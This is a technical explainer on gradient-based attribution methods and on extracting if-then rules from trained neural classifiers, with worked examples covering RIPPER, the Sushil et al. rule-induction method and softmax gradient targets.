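# Gradient-based attribution for extracting rules from neural classifiers

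## Classifiers, gradients and rules

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, for example newsgroup posts by topic or retinal photographs by severity of disease. It computes each decision using thousands or millions of learned numbers, and people cannot read its reasons directly from them. Rule extraction attempts to summarise a trained network in if-then rules that a person can follow. Gradient-based attribution, a separate technique, uses derivatives of the network's outputs to score how much each part of the input mattered. Some methods combine the two by supplying a rule-learning algorithm with derivatives that indicate which features matter and in which direction. Most experiments with these methods date from 2018 to 2021.

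### From features to probabilities

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers, called features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$. For text, the simplest list is a bag of words, which has one feature for each word in the vocabulary. The feature's value is the number of times the word appears in the document, and word order is ignored. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) uses a version that gives rarer words more weight. It sorts newsgroup posts into only four topics (medicine, space, electronics and cryptography), but uses 30,346 features.

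In their network the features pass through two hidden layers of 100 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The last layer then gives every class $c$ a raw score, its logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

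A toy version with three words, three classes and no hidden layers shows the arithmetic. Let the logits be

$$z_{\text{crypt}} = 2\,\text{key} - \text{orbit} - \text{patient}, \qquad z_{\text{space}} = 2\,\text{orbit} - 0.5\,\text{key}, \qquad z_{\text{med}} = 1.5\,\text{patient}.$$

A post that has "key" twice, "orbit" once and "patient" not at all gets logits of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to about 0.84 for cryptography, 0.11 for space and 0.04 for medicine. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^5$ cancels. A feature with the same weight in every logit therefore has no effect on the probabilities, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box*.

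### Three ways to score a feature

An attribution assigns each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output for one input. That output, written $S_c$, may be a logit or a softmax probability. Its gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which $S_c$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all $N$ derivatives in one backward pass.

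For the toy classifier, the gradient of the cryptography logit is $(2, -1, -1)$, which is just the weights and is the same for every post. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient varies between inputs because different inputs switch different units off.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from this comparison. In a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters, and a deep network has no such weights to inspect. Near a given input, though, a straight-line (first-order Taylor) approximation to the network does have them, and they are the derivatives. The resulting score, plain gradient saliency, is the absolute value

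$$A_i^c = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

A large gradient value means that a small change to the feature changes the output a lot. Simonyan and colleagues worked with images, where the values form a map of how strongly each pixel affects the output.

The absolute value is an awkward choice for rule extraction because it erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason. Restoring the sign is easy, but a derivative still describes the effect of a small change in a feature, not how much the feature has contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$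 are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second. But if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the ranking reverses, because the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final sum and the second for only \$10,000.

Gradient times input gives the second kind of answer:

$$A_i^c = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

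Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the product in 2016 as an improvement on noisy saliency maps, and described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. On the toy post it gives "key" a score of 4, "orbit" −1 and "patient" 0. The derivative for "patient" is −1, but its score is 0 because the word does not occur in the post. The three scores add up to the logit, 3, because this model is linear and has no constant term. The scores also add up to the logit in a ReLU network without constant terms, but they do not add up to the output in most other networks.

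What gradient times input cannot handle is saturation, where an output has risen as far as it can and gone flat. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small network with two inputs that shows the problem:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The output $y$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ both derivatives are zero, so multiplying each by its input also gives zero, even though the two inputs are the only reason $y$ is 1 rather than 0. Deleting one input at a time doesn't reveal their effect either, because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1.

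Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by looking at more than one point. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a reference input $x'$ (they call it a baseline) that stands for the absence of any signal. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$A_i^c = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

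With $x' = (0, 0)$ in the saturated network, both derivatives equal 1 along the first half of the line to $(1, 1)$ and 0 along the second half. Each derivative averages ½, so each input gets a score of ½.

The two halves add up to 1, which is exactly how far the output rose. This is the property of completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i^c = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

It holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, such as a ReLU network, and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, and integrating that rate along the line gives the total change. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, and they advise checking the total every time.

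Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Any path that advances steadily from the reference to the input gives scores with the same sum. The argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The scores also depend on the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images. For text, they replace each word's learned representation with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no real sentence. For a bag of words, however, the zero vector represents an empty document. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that zero is not necessarily a neutral input for the prediction and may be unlike anything in the data.

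### What a list of scores leaves out

The saturated network above behaves like a logical OR: with inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 if either input is. Now take a network that behaves like AND,

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. At $(1, 1)$, with the same reference input, its derivatives are 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second. Integrated gradients again gives ½ and ½. The two networks compute different functions, a person would describe them with different rules, and on this input their attributions are identical.

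Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the attribution methods they study can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly, because a single number per feature has too few degrees of freedom to represent interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic of the network. Sushil and colleagues extract rules for this reason, since a ranked list loses both how features combine and which classes they belong to. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, rank logic rules above attributions in explanatory power on similar grounds, because a saliency map is an implicit explanation and the person looking at it has to supply the reasoning.

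More examples help, though, because at $(1, 0)$ integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0 for the OR network but 0 and 0 for the AND network. Attributions for many inputs can therefore together contain information about how features combine that is missing from any single attribution, and a rule-learning algorithm can look for it.

### Rules and how to grade them

An if-then rule has a condition and a conclusion. In the simplest kind, the condition is a series of tests joined by "and", and the conclusion is a class. One rule from Sushil and colleagues for the electronics class has nine tests, eight of which require a word to be absent. The absence of "medication", for example, helps rule out the medicine class. A rule inducer is an algorithm that learns such rules from labelled examples.

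One rule rarely suffices for a class, and there are two common ways to organise several. The first is an ordered decision list, the form that *RuleMatrix* (2018) uses, in which a rule applies only if every rule before it has failed. For the toy classifier one might write:

1. IF "key" is present THEN cryptography
2. ELSE IF "orbit" is present THEN space
3. ELSE medicine

Such lists are compact, but some of their conditions are hidden. The second rule means "orbit is present and key is absent", and with twenty classes a reader may have to work through many earlier rules to understand a late one. Sushil and colleagues therefore prefer one-vs-rest rules, in which each class has a separate rule set that distinguishes it from all the others. A reader can understand the rules for space without looking at those for cryptography. However, a post may match more than one rule set, or none.

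The coverage of a rule is the number of examples to which it applies. Sushil and colleagues report it in a fraction, where 36/40 means that the rule covers 40 posts and gets 36 of them right. In an ordered list, a late rule can cover only the examples that earlier rules did not, so low coverage there is not a serious flaw. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) uses "completeness" for the share of all examples that the rules cover, which is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

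Accuracy measures how well the rules match the correct labels, while fidelity measures how well they match the classifier's own predictions, including its mistakes. The toy list is not perfectly faithful. For a post with "key" once and "orbit" twice, the classifier's logits are 0 for cryptography, 3.5 for space and 0 for medicine, so it predicts space, but the list predicts cryptography.

The two measures can lie far apart. Suppose that a mediocre classifier with two classes gets 70 of 100 documents right, and that someone extracts rules from it with these results:

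| | Rules agree with classifier | Rules disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Classifier wrong | 28 | 2 | 30 |

The rules agree with the classifier on 95 of the 100 documents, 67 that both get right and 28 that both get wrong, so their fidelity is 95%. Their accuracy is only 69%. They are right on those 67 documents and on 2 more where they disagree with a wrong prediction, since there are only two classes. A rule set that got all 100 documents right would be a better classifier but a worse explanation, because its fidelity would be 70%. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, call fidelity arguably the most important property an explanation can have.

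Sushil and colleagues measure fidelity with an F-score for each class rather than a plain percentage. The score combines the share of posts the rules assign to the class that the network also assigns there, and the share of the network's posts in that class that the rules recover. They average the scores over the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

### Inside the network or outside it

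Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, and they still classify the methods by a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995. In this scheme, decompositional methods derive rules from the network's individual units. A typical one takes each hidden and output unit in turn, searches for combinations of inputs that are enough to activate it, writes each combination as a rule, and then merges the rules of all the units into rules that run from input to output. A unit with $n$ binary inputs has up to $2^n$ input combinations, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, so a search could cover only a tiny fraction of them for a unit with 30,346 inputs.

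Pedagogical methods train a readable model on a network's inputs and predictions, without examining the network's internals. The classic example is TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from queries to the network (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). These methods work on any classifier, and the review *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) rates them better than decompositional methods on computing time. But they don't use the network's weights, which could help identify which of 30,346 features are important.

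Andrews and colleagues' third category, "eclectic", covers methods that use knowledge of a network's internals to assist an ordinary rule learner. Gradient-based extraction fits this category because computing a gradient requires access to the weights, while the rules connect inputs directly to predictions without referring to hidden units. The idea is older than current attribution methods. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a "causal index" from the 1990s that multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. The sign of the total gives the direction of influence. A gradient is the same sum, except that each product also includes the slopes of the activation functions along the path.

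All of these attributions require a choice of target output, which is the output or combination of outputs to differentiate. The target can be the score of the predicted class, the correct class, or one fixed class for every input, or it can be the score of one class minus that of its rivals. It is not yet clear how much this choice changes the rules, or which choice suits which purpose.

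## How gradients are turned into rules

An early use of gradients in rule extraction was to decide which inputs the rules could leave out. Viktor, Engelbrecht and Cloete (1995), in *Reduction of symbolic rules from artificial neural networks using sensitivity analysis*, looked for inputs that were irrelevant to a trained network and eliminated them, which made the extracted rules fewer and shorter. Suppose that a network approves loans on the basis of three yes-or-no inputs, and that an extraction algorithm produces these rules:

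1. IF income is high AND debt is low AND the applicant rents THEN approve
2. IF income is high AND debt is low AND the applicant does not rent THEN approve

If the network hardly responds to whether the applicant rents, removing that input leaves one rule with two conditions.

Removing inputs also makes extraction faster. An algorithm that searches through combinations of yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 to consider with ten inputs, but only 128 with seven.

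Sensitivity analysis, the technique that identifies the irrelevant inputs, measures how much an output responds to small changes. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, bases it on first-order derivatives of the network's output, the same quantities that make up a saliency map. But a derivative describes the network at one input, and discarding a feature for good requires a single score for the whole dataset. Sushil and colleagues, who took their version from a 1998 paper by Engelbrecht and Cloete, use the root mean square over $P$ examples, and then the largest value over the classes:

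$$\Phi_i = \max_c \sqrt{\frac{1}{P} \sum_{j=1}^{P} \left( \frac{\partial S_c(x^{(j)})}{\partial x_i} \right)^2 }$$

Squaring prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. Taking the maximum protects a feature that matters to only one class. Using many examples also helps with saturation, since a feature whose derivative is zero at one input may have a large derivative at another.

The gradient is only a filter here. Squaring removes its sign, and the algorithm that then extracts the rules does not use derivatives.

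### Rules that people read off attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues used attributions to suggest rules, with a person in place of the rule inducer. Their example was question classification, which means predicting the type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Hand-written systems for this task look for trigger phrases. For instance, a question that starts with "when" probably calls for a date.

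"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes a network trained to predict what type of answer a question about a data table calls for. Integrated gradients gave each word a score for its contribution to the prediction, and the words were coloured by score. Many of the highlighted words matched rules that people already used, such as "how many" for a number. Others suggested new rules, such as "total number", also for a number. The network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, as in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", which was plainly an accident of the data.

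Whether "charles" belongs in the rules depends on the rules' purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted ideas for a rule-based system, so they considered it an undesirable correlation. Someone summarising the network would have to keep it, because a faithful summary includes the network's mistakes.

Reading rules by eye also leaves gaps. Integrated gradients scores "total" and "number" separately, and a person joined them into a phrase. A highlighted word in one question also doesn't show the rule's coverage (how many other questions contain the word) or its fidelity (how often the network gives those questions the same answer), so someone has to measure both by counting.

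### Turning documents into signed features

Sushil and colleagues automated this work in 2018, using the newsgroup classifier described earlier. For each document $x^{(j)}$, they find the class $m_j$ that the network predicts and differentiate the output for that class with respect to every feature:

$$m_j = \arg\max_c S_c(x^{(j)}), \qquad g_i^{(j)} = \frac{\partial S_{m_j}(x^{(j)})}{\partial x_i}$$

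This method uses the predicted-class target, so the output it differentiates varies from document to document. For example, it takes the gradient of the space output for a post the network assigns to space, and of the medicine output for a post the network assigns to medicine.

They then multiply each derivative by the feature's value and keep only the sign of the product:

$$s_i^{(j)} = \operatorname{sign}\!\left( x_i^{(j)} \, g_i^{(j)} \right) \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

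The result is a signed feature. Feature values in a bag of words are never negative, so multiplying the derivative by them keeps its sign for words that occur in the document and gives 0 for words that do not. A 0 could also mean that a word occurs but has a derivative of exactly zero. Sushil and colleagues checked the test documents and found this for only one feature in one document, so in their rules 0 means that the word is absent.

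Each product of a word weight and a derivative is reduced to its sign to make the rules readable, since "circuit = +1" is easier to understand than a condition requiring the product to exceed 0.017. However, the sign doesn't show how strong the effect is, so a word that nearly decides the prediction gets the same +1 as one that barely changes it.

The value −1 is easy to misread. In their poster, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, in *Rule induction for global explanation of neural nets*, describe +1 as a high feature value that goes with a high probability, and −1 as a low value that goes with a high probability. They print the values in rules as "high", "low" and "absent". But a signed feature can be −1 only if the word is present, and its value may be as high as in any other document. What −1 means is that a slightly lower value would have given the class a slightly higher output. For example,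 one of their rules for the space class is

IF "idea" = +1 AND "probably" = −1 THEN space

It applies to posts that contain both words, where "idea" counts towards the predicted class and "probably" counts against it.

The signs for each document refer to the class the network predicted for it, so "probably" is −1 in a post classified as space if the word lowers the output for space, and −1 in a post classified as medicine if it lowers the output for medicine. The rule inducer receives the same −1 in both cases. To check whether a new post satisfies "probably = −1", a person has to run the network, find the class it predicts, and differentiate the output for that class, rather than just read the post.

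### Choosing 1,000 features

Searching for rules over all 30,346 features would be slow and could produce complicated rules, so Sushil and colleagues keep 1,000 features and try two ways of choosing them.

One is the root-mean-square score $\Phi_i$ above. It uses the gradients of all four class outputs for every document, not just the output for the predicted class, and does not use the correct labels.

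The other is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a signed feature reduces uncertainty about the document's correct label $y$ in the training data:

$$I(s_i; y) = \sum_{s} \sum_{c} P(s_i = s,\, y = c) \, \log_2 \frac{P(s_i = s,\, y = c)}{P(s_i = s)\, P(y = c)}$$

The score is 0 if the sign and the label are independent. With four equally common classes, a word with sign +1 in every electronics post and absent from all other posts scores 0.81 bits.

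A word that occurs in only 5 of the roughly 2,140 training posts cannot score more than about 0.03 bits of mutual information, however well it predicts the label. Its $\Phi_i$ can still be large if the network would react strongly to the word, because the derivative is defined for every post, including those that do not contain the word. Another drawback of using mutual information to explain a network is that it favours features that predict the correct labels, which sometimes differ from the network's predictions.

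### How RIPPER grows and prunes a rule

In the last step, Sushil and colleagues give the signed features to RIPPER, a rule inducer William Cohen published in 1995, and run it separately for each class. To get the rules for electronics, they label a document positive if the network predicts electronics and negative otherwise. They don't use the correct labels at this stage.

RIPPER randomly divides the documents into a growing set and a pruning set. It starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so covers every document, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it chooses the condition with the highest information gain on the growing set. The usual formula is

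$$\text{gain} = p_1 \left( \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_1 + n_1} - \log_2 \frac{p_0}{p_0 + n_0} \right)$$

where $p_0$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative documents that the rule covers before the new condition, and $p_1$ and $n_1$ are the numbers it covers afterwards. The bracket measures how much purer the rule becomes, and the factor $p_1$ rewards it for still covering many positives.

Suppose that the growing set has 100 posts, 25 of which the network assigns to electronics. The condition "circuit = +1" covers 10 posts, 9 of them electronics, so its gain is $9 \times (\log_2 0.9 - \log_2 0.25) \approx 16.6$. The condition "use = +1" covers 40 posts, 20 of them electronics, so its gain is $20 \times (\log_2 0.5 - \log_2 0.25) = 20$. RIPPER therefore starts the rule with "use = +1", though it is less accurate. If adding "just = −1" then leaves 12 electronics posts and no negatives,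 its gain is 12. The numbers are invented, but the first electronics rule that Sushil and colleagues print has these two conditions.

A rule that fits the growing set perfectly may include conditions that help only by chance, so RIPPER next tests it on the pruning set. It deletes conditions from the end of the rule for as long as this lowers the error rate. For example, if a rule is right on 6 of the 8 pruning posts it covers, and on 9 of 11 without its last condition, RIPPER deletes that condition because the error rate falls from 25% to about 18%.

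RIPPER then removes the documents that the finished rule covers and grows another rule from the rest. It stops when a new rule is wrong about more than half of the pruning documents it covers. A final "else: others" rule labels any document that no other rule covers. The full algorithm, RIPPER-k, also revisits the rules $k$ times to check whether revised versions would work better together.

RIPPER writes rules for the less common class and assigns all remaining documents to the more common one, so it cannot describe a class that makes up most of the documents. If several words nearly always occur together, it may use only one of them, even if the network relies on them all. The rules also depend on how the documents are randomly split and on the minimum number of positive examples each rule must cover. Sushil and colleagues therefore try 50 random seeds and a range of minimum values, and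 keep the rule set with the highest fidelity.

They both learn and score these rules on the test documents, about 1,580 posts, because they want the best available description of what the network did and do not intend to apply the rules to other tasks. This aim is legitimate, but the fidelity they report therefore measures how well the rules summarise predictions that RIPPER has already used, not how well they would predict the network's output for new posts.

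The same program can also produce rules for other purposes. The README that Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans published with their code offers explanations of the network's predictions, of the patterns it captured from the training data, and of the patterns in the original data. The inputs to the rule inducer differ as follows:

| What the rules describe | Documents | Features | Labels to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
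| The network's predictions | Test | Signs for the predicted class | The network's predictions |
| Patterns the network captured | Training | Signs for the correct class | Correct labels |
| Patterns in the data | Training | Original inputs, without gradients | Correct labels |

The second row uses the gold-class target, meaning that Sushil and colleagues differentiate the output for each document's correct class. Besides the documents, it differs from the first row in which output is differentiated and which labels the rules are meant to reproduce.

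### Probability or logit?

In the 2018 method, Sushil and colleagues differentiate "the predicted output" of a network that ends in a softmax layer. This term could mean either the probability of the predicted class or its logit, but most of their wording suggests the probability. In the paper, they explain a positive sign as a positive correlation with the probability of the class, and in the poster they refer to correlations between feature values and predicted output probabilities.

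This is good evidence but not proof, because in many deep-learning programs the network returns logits and the loss function applies the softmax. The "output" in a program may therefore not be the output in a diagram of the network. The README lists the commands for running the program but doesn't state which quantity the program differentiates.

Logits and probabilities give the same predicted class, but their gradients can differ in sign. A word that raises the predicted class's logit, but raises a rival's logit more, can lower the predicted class's probability. Its signed feature would then be +1 for the logit and −1 for the probability.

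### Extending the method to sequences of words

A bag of words cannot distinguish "infection, no fever" from "fever, no infection". Recurrent neural networks read a text one word at a time and update an internal state as they go, so word order can affect the prediction. Sushil, Suster and Daelemans adapted their method to these networks in 2020 under the name UNRAVEL and published the work in 2021 as *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*.

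Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans used gradients because rules learned only from a network's inputs and predictions can miss how the network works. Their poster on the method, *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*, points out that such rules could describe completely different patterns from the network's and still give the same outputs.

The new difficulty is that a word is no longer a single number. The network represents the word at position $t$ by an embedding, a learned vector $e_t$ with $d$ dimensions, and the networks on the poster use 50 or 100 dimensions. The gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to that word is therefore also a vector, $g_t$, and a rule inducer needs a single score for the word. Three simple ways to pool the dimensions are the length of the gradient, the sum of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding:

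$$r_t^{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{d} g_{t,l}^2}, \qquad r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{l=1}^{d} g_{t,l}, \qquad r_t^{\text{dot}} = \sum_{l=1}^{d} e_{t,l}\, g_{t,l}$$

The gradient's length, the sum of its components and its dot product with the embedding can even imply opposite directions for a word's effect. For an embedding of $(2, -1)$ and a gradient of $(0.1, 0.3)$, the length is about 0.32, the sum is 0.4 and the dot product is −0.1. The length is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The sum can be positive or negative, but its sign depends on how training happened to orient the embedding dimensions. Reversing the sign of one dimension in every word's embedding, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would leave every prediction unchanged but could change the sum. The dot product would stay the same, because the embedding and the gradient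 would both change sign in that dimension.

The score on the poster is the dot product, which is gradient times input summed over the dimensions of the embedding. This makes it the closest equivalent of the score in the 2018 method. It estimates how much the output would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the word's embedding.

UNRAVEL then combines words into skipgrams, which are sequences of words in their original order that may leave out words in between. For example, the sentence "no signs of infection found" contains the skipgram "no of infection", which omits "signs". The score of a skipgram is the mean of the scores of its $n$ words:

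$$q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_{t_k}$$

Treating a skipgram as one feature lets a rule refer to a phrase such as "no infection". The skipgram's score is the mean of its words' scores, which doesn't measure their combined effect. If "no" scores −0.6, "of" scores 0 and "infection" scores +0.3, the skipgram scores −0.1 and looks unimportant, even if the negation determines the network's prediction. The word scores can still reflect some context, because the gradient for "infection" may depend on whether "no" comes before it.

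Sushil and colleagues keep the most important skipgrams and convert their scores into five levels: high positive, low positive, low negative, high negative, and absent from the text. These levels preserve some information about strength that was lost with the three values used in 2018. The poster defines the levels by their impact on the output probability, which again suggests that the gradient is taken of the probability.

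The rule inducer is also different. PART, which Eibe Frank and Ian Witten introduced in 1998, obtains rules from decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples through a series of tests on their features, and each path from the first test to a final answer, or leaf, can be written as an if-then rule. PART builds just enough of a tree to find some reliable leaves and turns the leaf that covers the most examples into a rule. It then discards the tree, removes the examples the rule covers, and builds another tree from the rest.

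The result is one ordered decision list for all the classes, instead of RIPPER's separate rule set for each class. The later rules therefore have the hidden conditions described earlier. UNRAVEL learns its list from the training documents, so fidelity can be measured on documents the rule inducer has not used.

### A worked example with three documents

A small classifier makes it possible to follow the 2018 method by hand. It assigns documents to electronics, medicine or space on the basis of four words, and each feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features:

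| Class | circuit | dose | orbit | just |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Space | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

"Circuit", "dose" and "orbit" each support one class. "Just" raises all three logits, but raises the medicine logit twice as much as the others.

Document A contains "circuit" and "just", document B contains "dose" and "just", and document C contains "orbit" and "just". For A, the electronics logit is 2 + 1 = 3, the medicine logit is 2 and the space logit is 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The results for all three documents are:

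| Document | Logits (electronics, medicine, space) | Probabilities | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: circuit, just | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | Electronics |
| B: dose, just | 1, 4, 1 | 0.045, 0.909, 0.045 | Medicine |
| C: orbit, just | 1, 2, 3 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | Space |

The next step is to differentiate the probability of the predicted class. This gives the following derivatives:

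| Document | Output | circuit | dose | orbit | just |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of electronics | 0.445 | −0.326 | −0.120 | −0.163 |
| B | Probability of medicine | −0.082 | 0.165 | −0.082 | 0.082 |
| C | Probability of space | −0.120 | −0.326 | 0.445 | −0.163 |

The derivative for "just" in document A is negative even though the word has a positive weight for electronics. Increasing "just" by a small amount $h$ adds $h$ to the logits for electronics and space and $2h$ to the logit for medicine. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the effect is the same as adding $h$ to the medicine logit alone. This raises the probability of medicine and lowers the other two.

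Multiplying by the features sets the absent words to 0, and taking signs gives the table that goes to the rule inducer:

| Document | circuit | dose | orbit | just | Class to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Electronics |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | Medicine |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Space |

Three documents are too few to divide into a growing set and a pruning set, so suppose that the collection contains many copies of each. One condition is then enough for each class, and a possible rule set is:

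- IF "circuit" = +1 THEN electronics, ELSE others
- IF "dose" = +1 THEN medicine, ELSE others
- IF "orbit" = +1 THEN space, ELSE others

These rules reproduce every prediction and agree with what a person would expect from the weights, but other rules would also reproduce the predictions. For medicine, "just = +1" covers exactly the same documents as "dose = +1" and has the same information gain, so RIPPER could choose either, even though every document in the collection contains the word "just".

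## What changes mathematically when the target output changes

The target output affects whether a rule can use the word "just". The classifier, documents and predictions would stay the same if the method of Sushil and colleagues differentiated the predicted class's logit instead of its probability, but "just" would be +1 in all three example documents, so no rule could use it.

### The possible targets

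One of the two decisions in choosing a target is which class to use. Gradients for the predicted class help explain the network's prediction. Gradients for the gold class show what the network uses as evidence for the correct answer, which helps in studying errors but requires labels. Gradients for a fixed class, such as electronics, show how every document bears on that class, so +1 means the same thing throughout the dataset.

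The other decision is what to compute from the class scores. For a chosen class $t$ among $C$ classes, with every other class $s$ as a rival, the main options are:

| Target | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z_t$ | What raises the score of $t$? |
| Probability | $p_t$ | What makes $t$ more probable? |
| Contrast with a named rival $b$ | $z_t - z_b$ | Why $t$ and not $b$? |
| Contrast with the runner-up | $z_t - \max_{s \neq t} z_s$ | Why $t$ and not the next-best class? |
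| Contrast with the mean rival | $z_t - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s \neq t} z_s$ | Why $t$ and not a typical other class? |
| Contrast with weighted rivals | $z_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}$ | Why $t$ and not the others, counting likely rivals most? |

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the named-rival version for image classifiers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls questions like "why husky?" pointwise and questions like "why husky and not shih-tzu?" contrastive. It also distinguishes questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as "why dog?". For a group, one could differentiate the total probability of all the dog classes.

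Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people who ask why an input got a certain class usually want to know why it didn't get another one. Much of the attribution literature nevertheless doesn't specify which output to differentiate. For example, *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), defines the score to be differentiated as either a logit or a softmax probability. The choice matters because the two have different gradients.

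### The gradient of a probability is a contrast

Raising the logit of $t$ raises $p_t$, and raising a rival's logit lowers it. Differentiating the softmax function gives the two rates:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t\, p_s \quad (s \neq t).$$

A feature can affect $p_t$ through every logit, so the chain rule adds up all these effects. Writing $\nabla$ for the list of derivatives with respect to the features,

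$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - p_t \sum_{s \neq t} p_s\, \nabla z_s.$$

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_t$. Dividing each of them by this total gives weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t} = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}.$$

These are the probabilities that softmax would give the rivals if $t$ were not an option. Taking the common factor outside the bracket then gives

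$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big].$$

The gradient of a probability is therefore a positive number times the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. In document A, whose predicted class is electronics, the weights are 0.731 for medicine and 0.269 for space. The derivatives of the electronics, medicine and space logits with respect to "just" are 1, 2 and 1, so the difference is $1 - (0.731 \times 2 + 0.269 \times 1) = -0.731$. Multiplying this by the positive number, $0.665 \times 0.335$, gives −0.163 as the derivative of the probability.

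The calculus is standard. Wang and Wang's contribution was to interpret the bracketed expression as a contrastive explanation. They proposed the weighted contrast to answer "why not other classes?" and proved that gradient methods produce it automatically when they explain the probability. Computing it therefore takes one backward pass instead of one for each class. Their proof also means that a method's name isn't enough to tell whether it is pointwise or contrastive. Elisha and colleagues list integrated gradients as a pointwise method, but Sundararajan and colleagues defined it for a function with values between 0 and 1, and if that function is a softmax probability, the result is contrastive.

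Two close relatives of the probability have the same bracket with a different factor in front:

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big[\dots\Big], \qquad \nabla \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \Big[\dots\Big].$$

The second quantity is the log-odds of class $t$, which is the same as the contrast with weighted rivals in the table above. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) uses it as one of three contrastive targets for image heat maps, alongside the contrasts with the mean rival and the runner-up. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by positive factors, so each feature has the same sign under all three. Sushil and colleagues keep only the sign of gradient times input, so they would get identical signed features from any of the three, but could get different ones from the logit.

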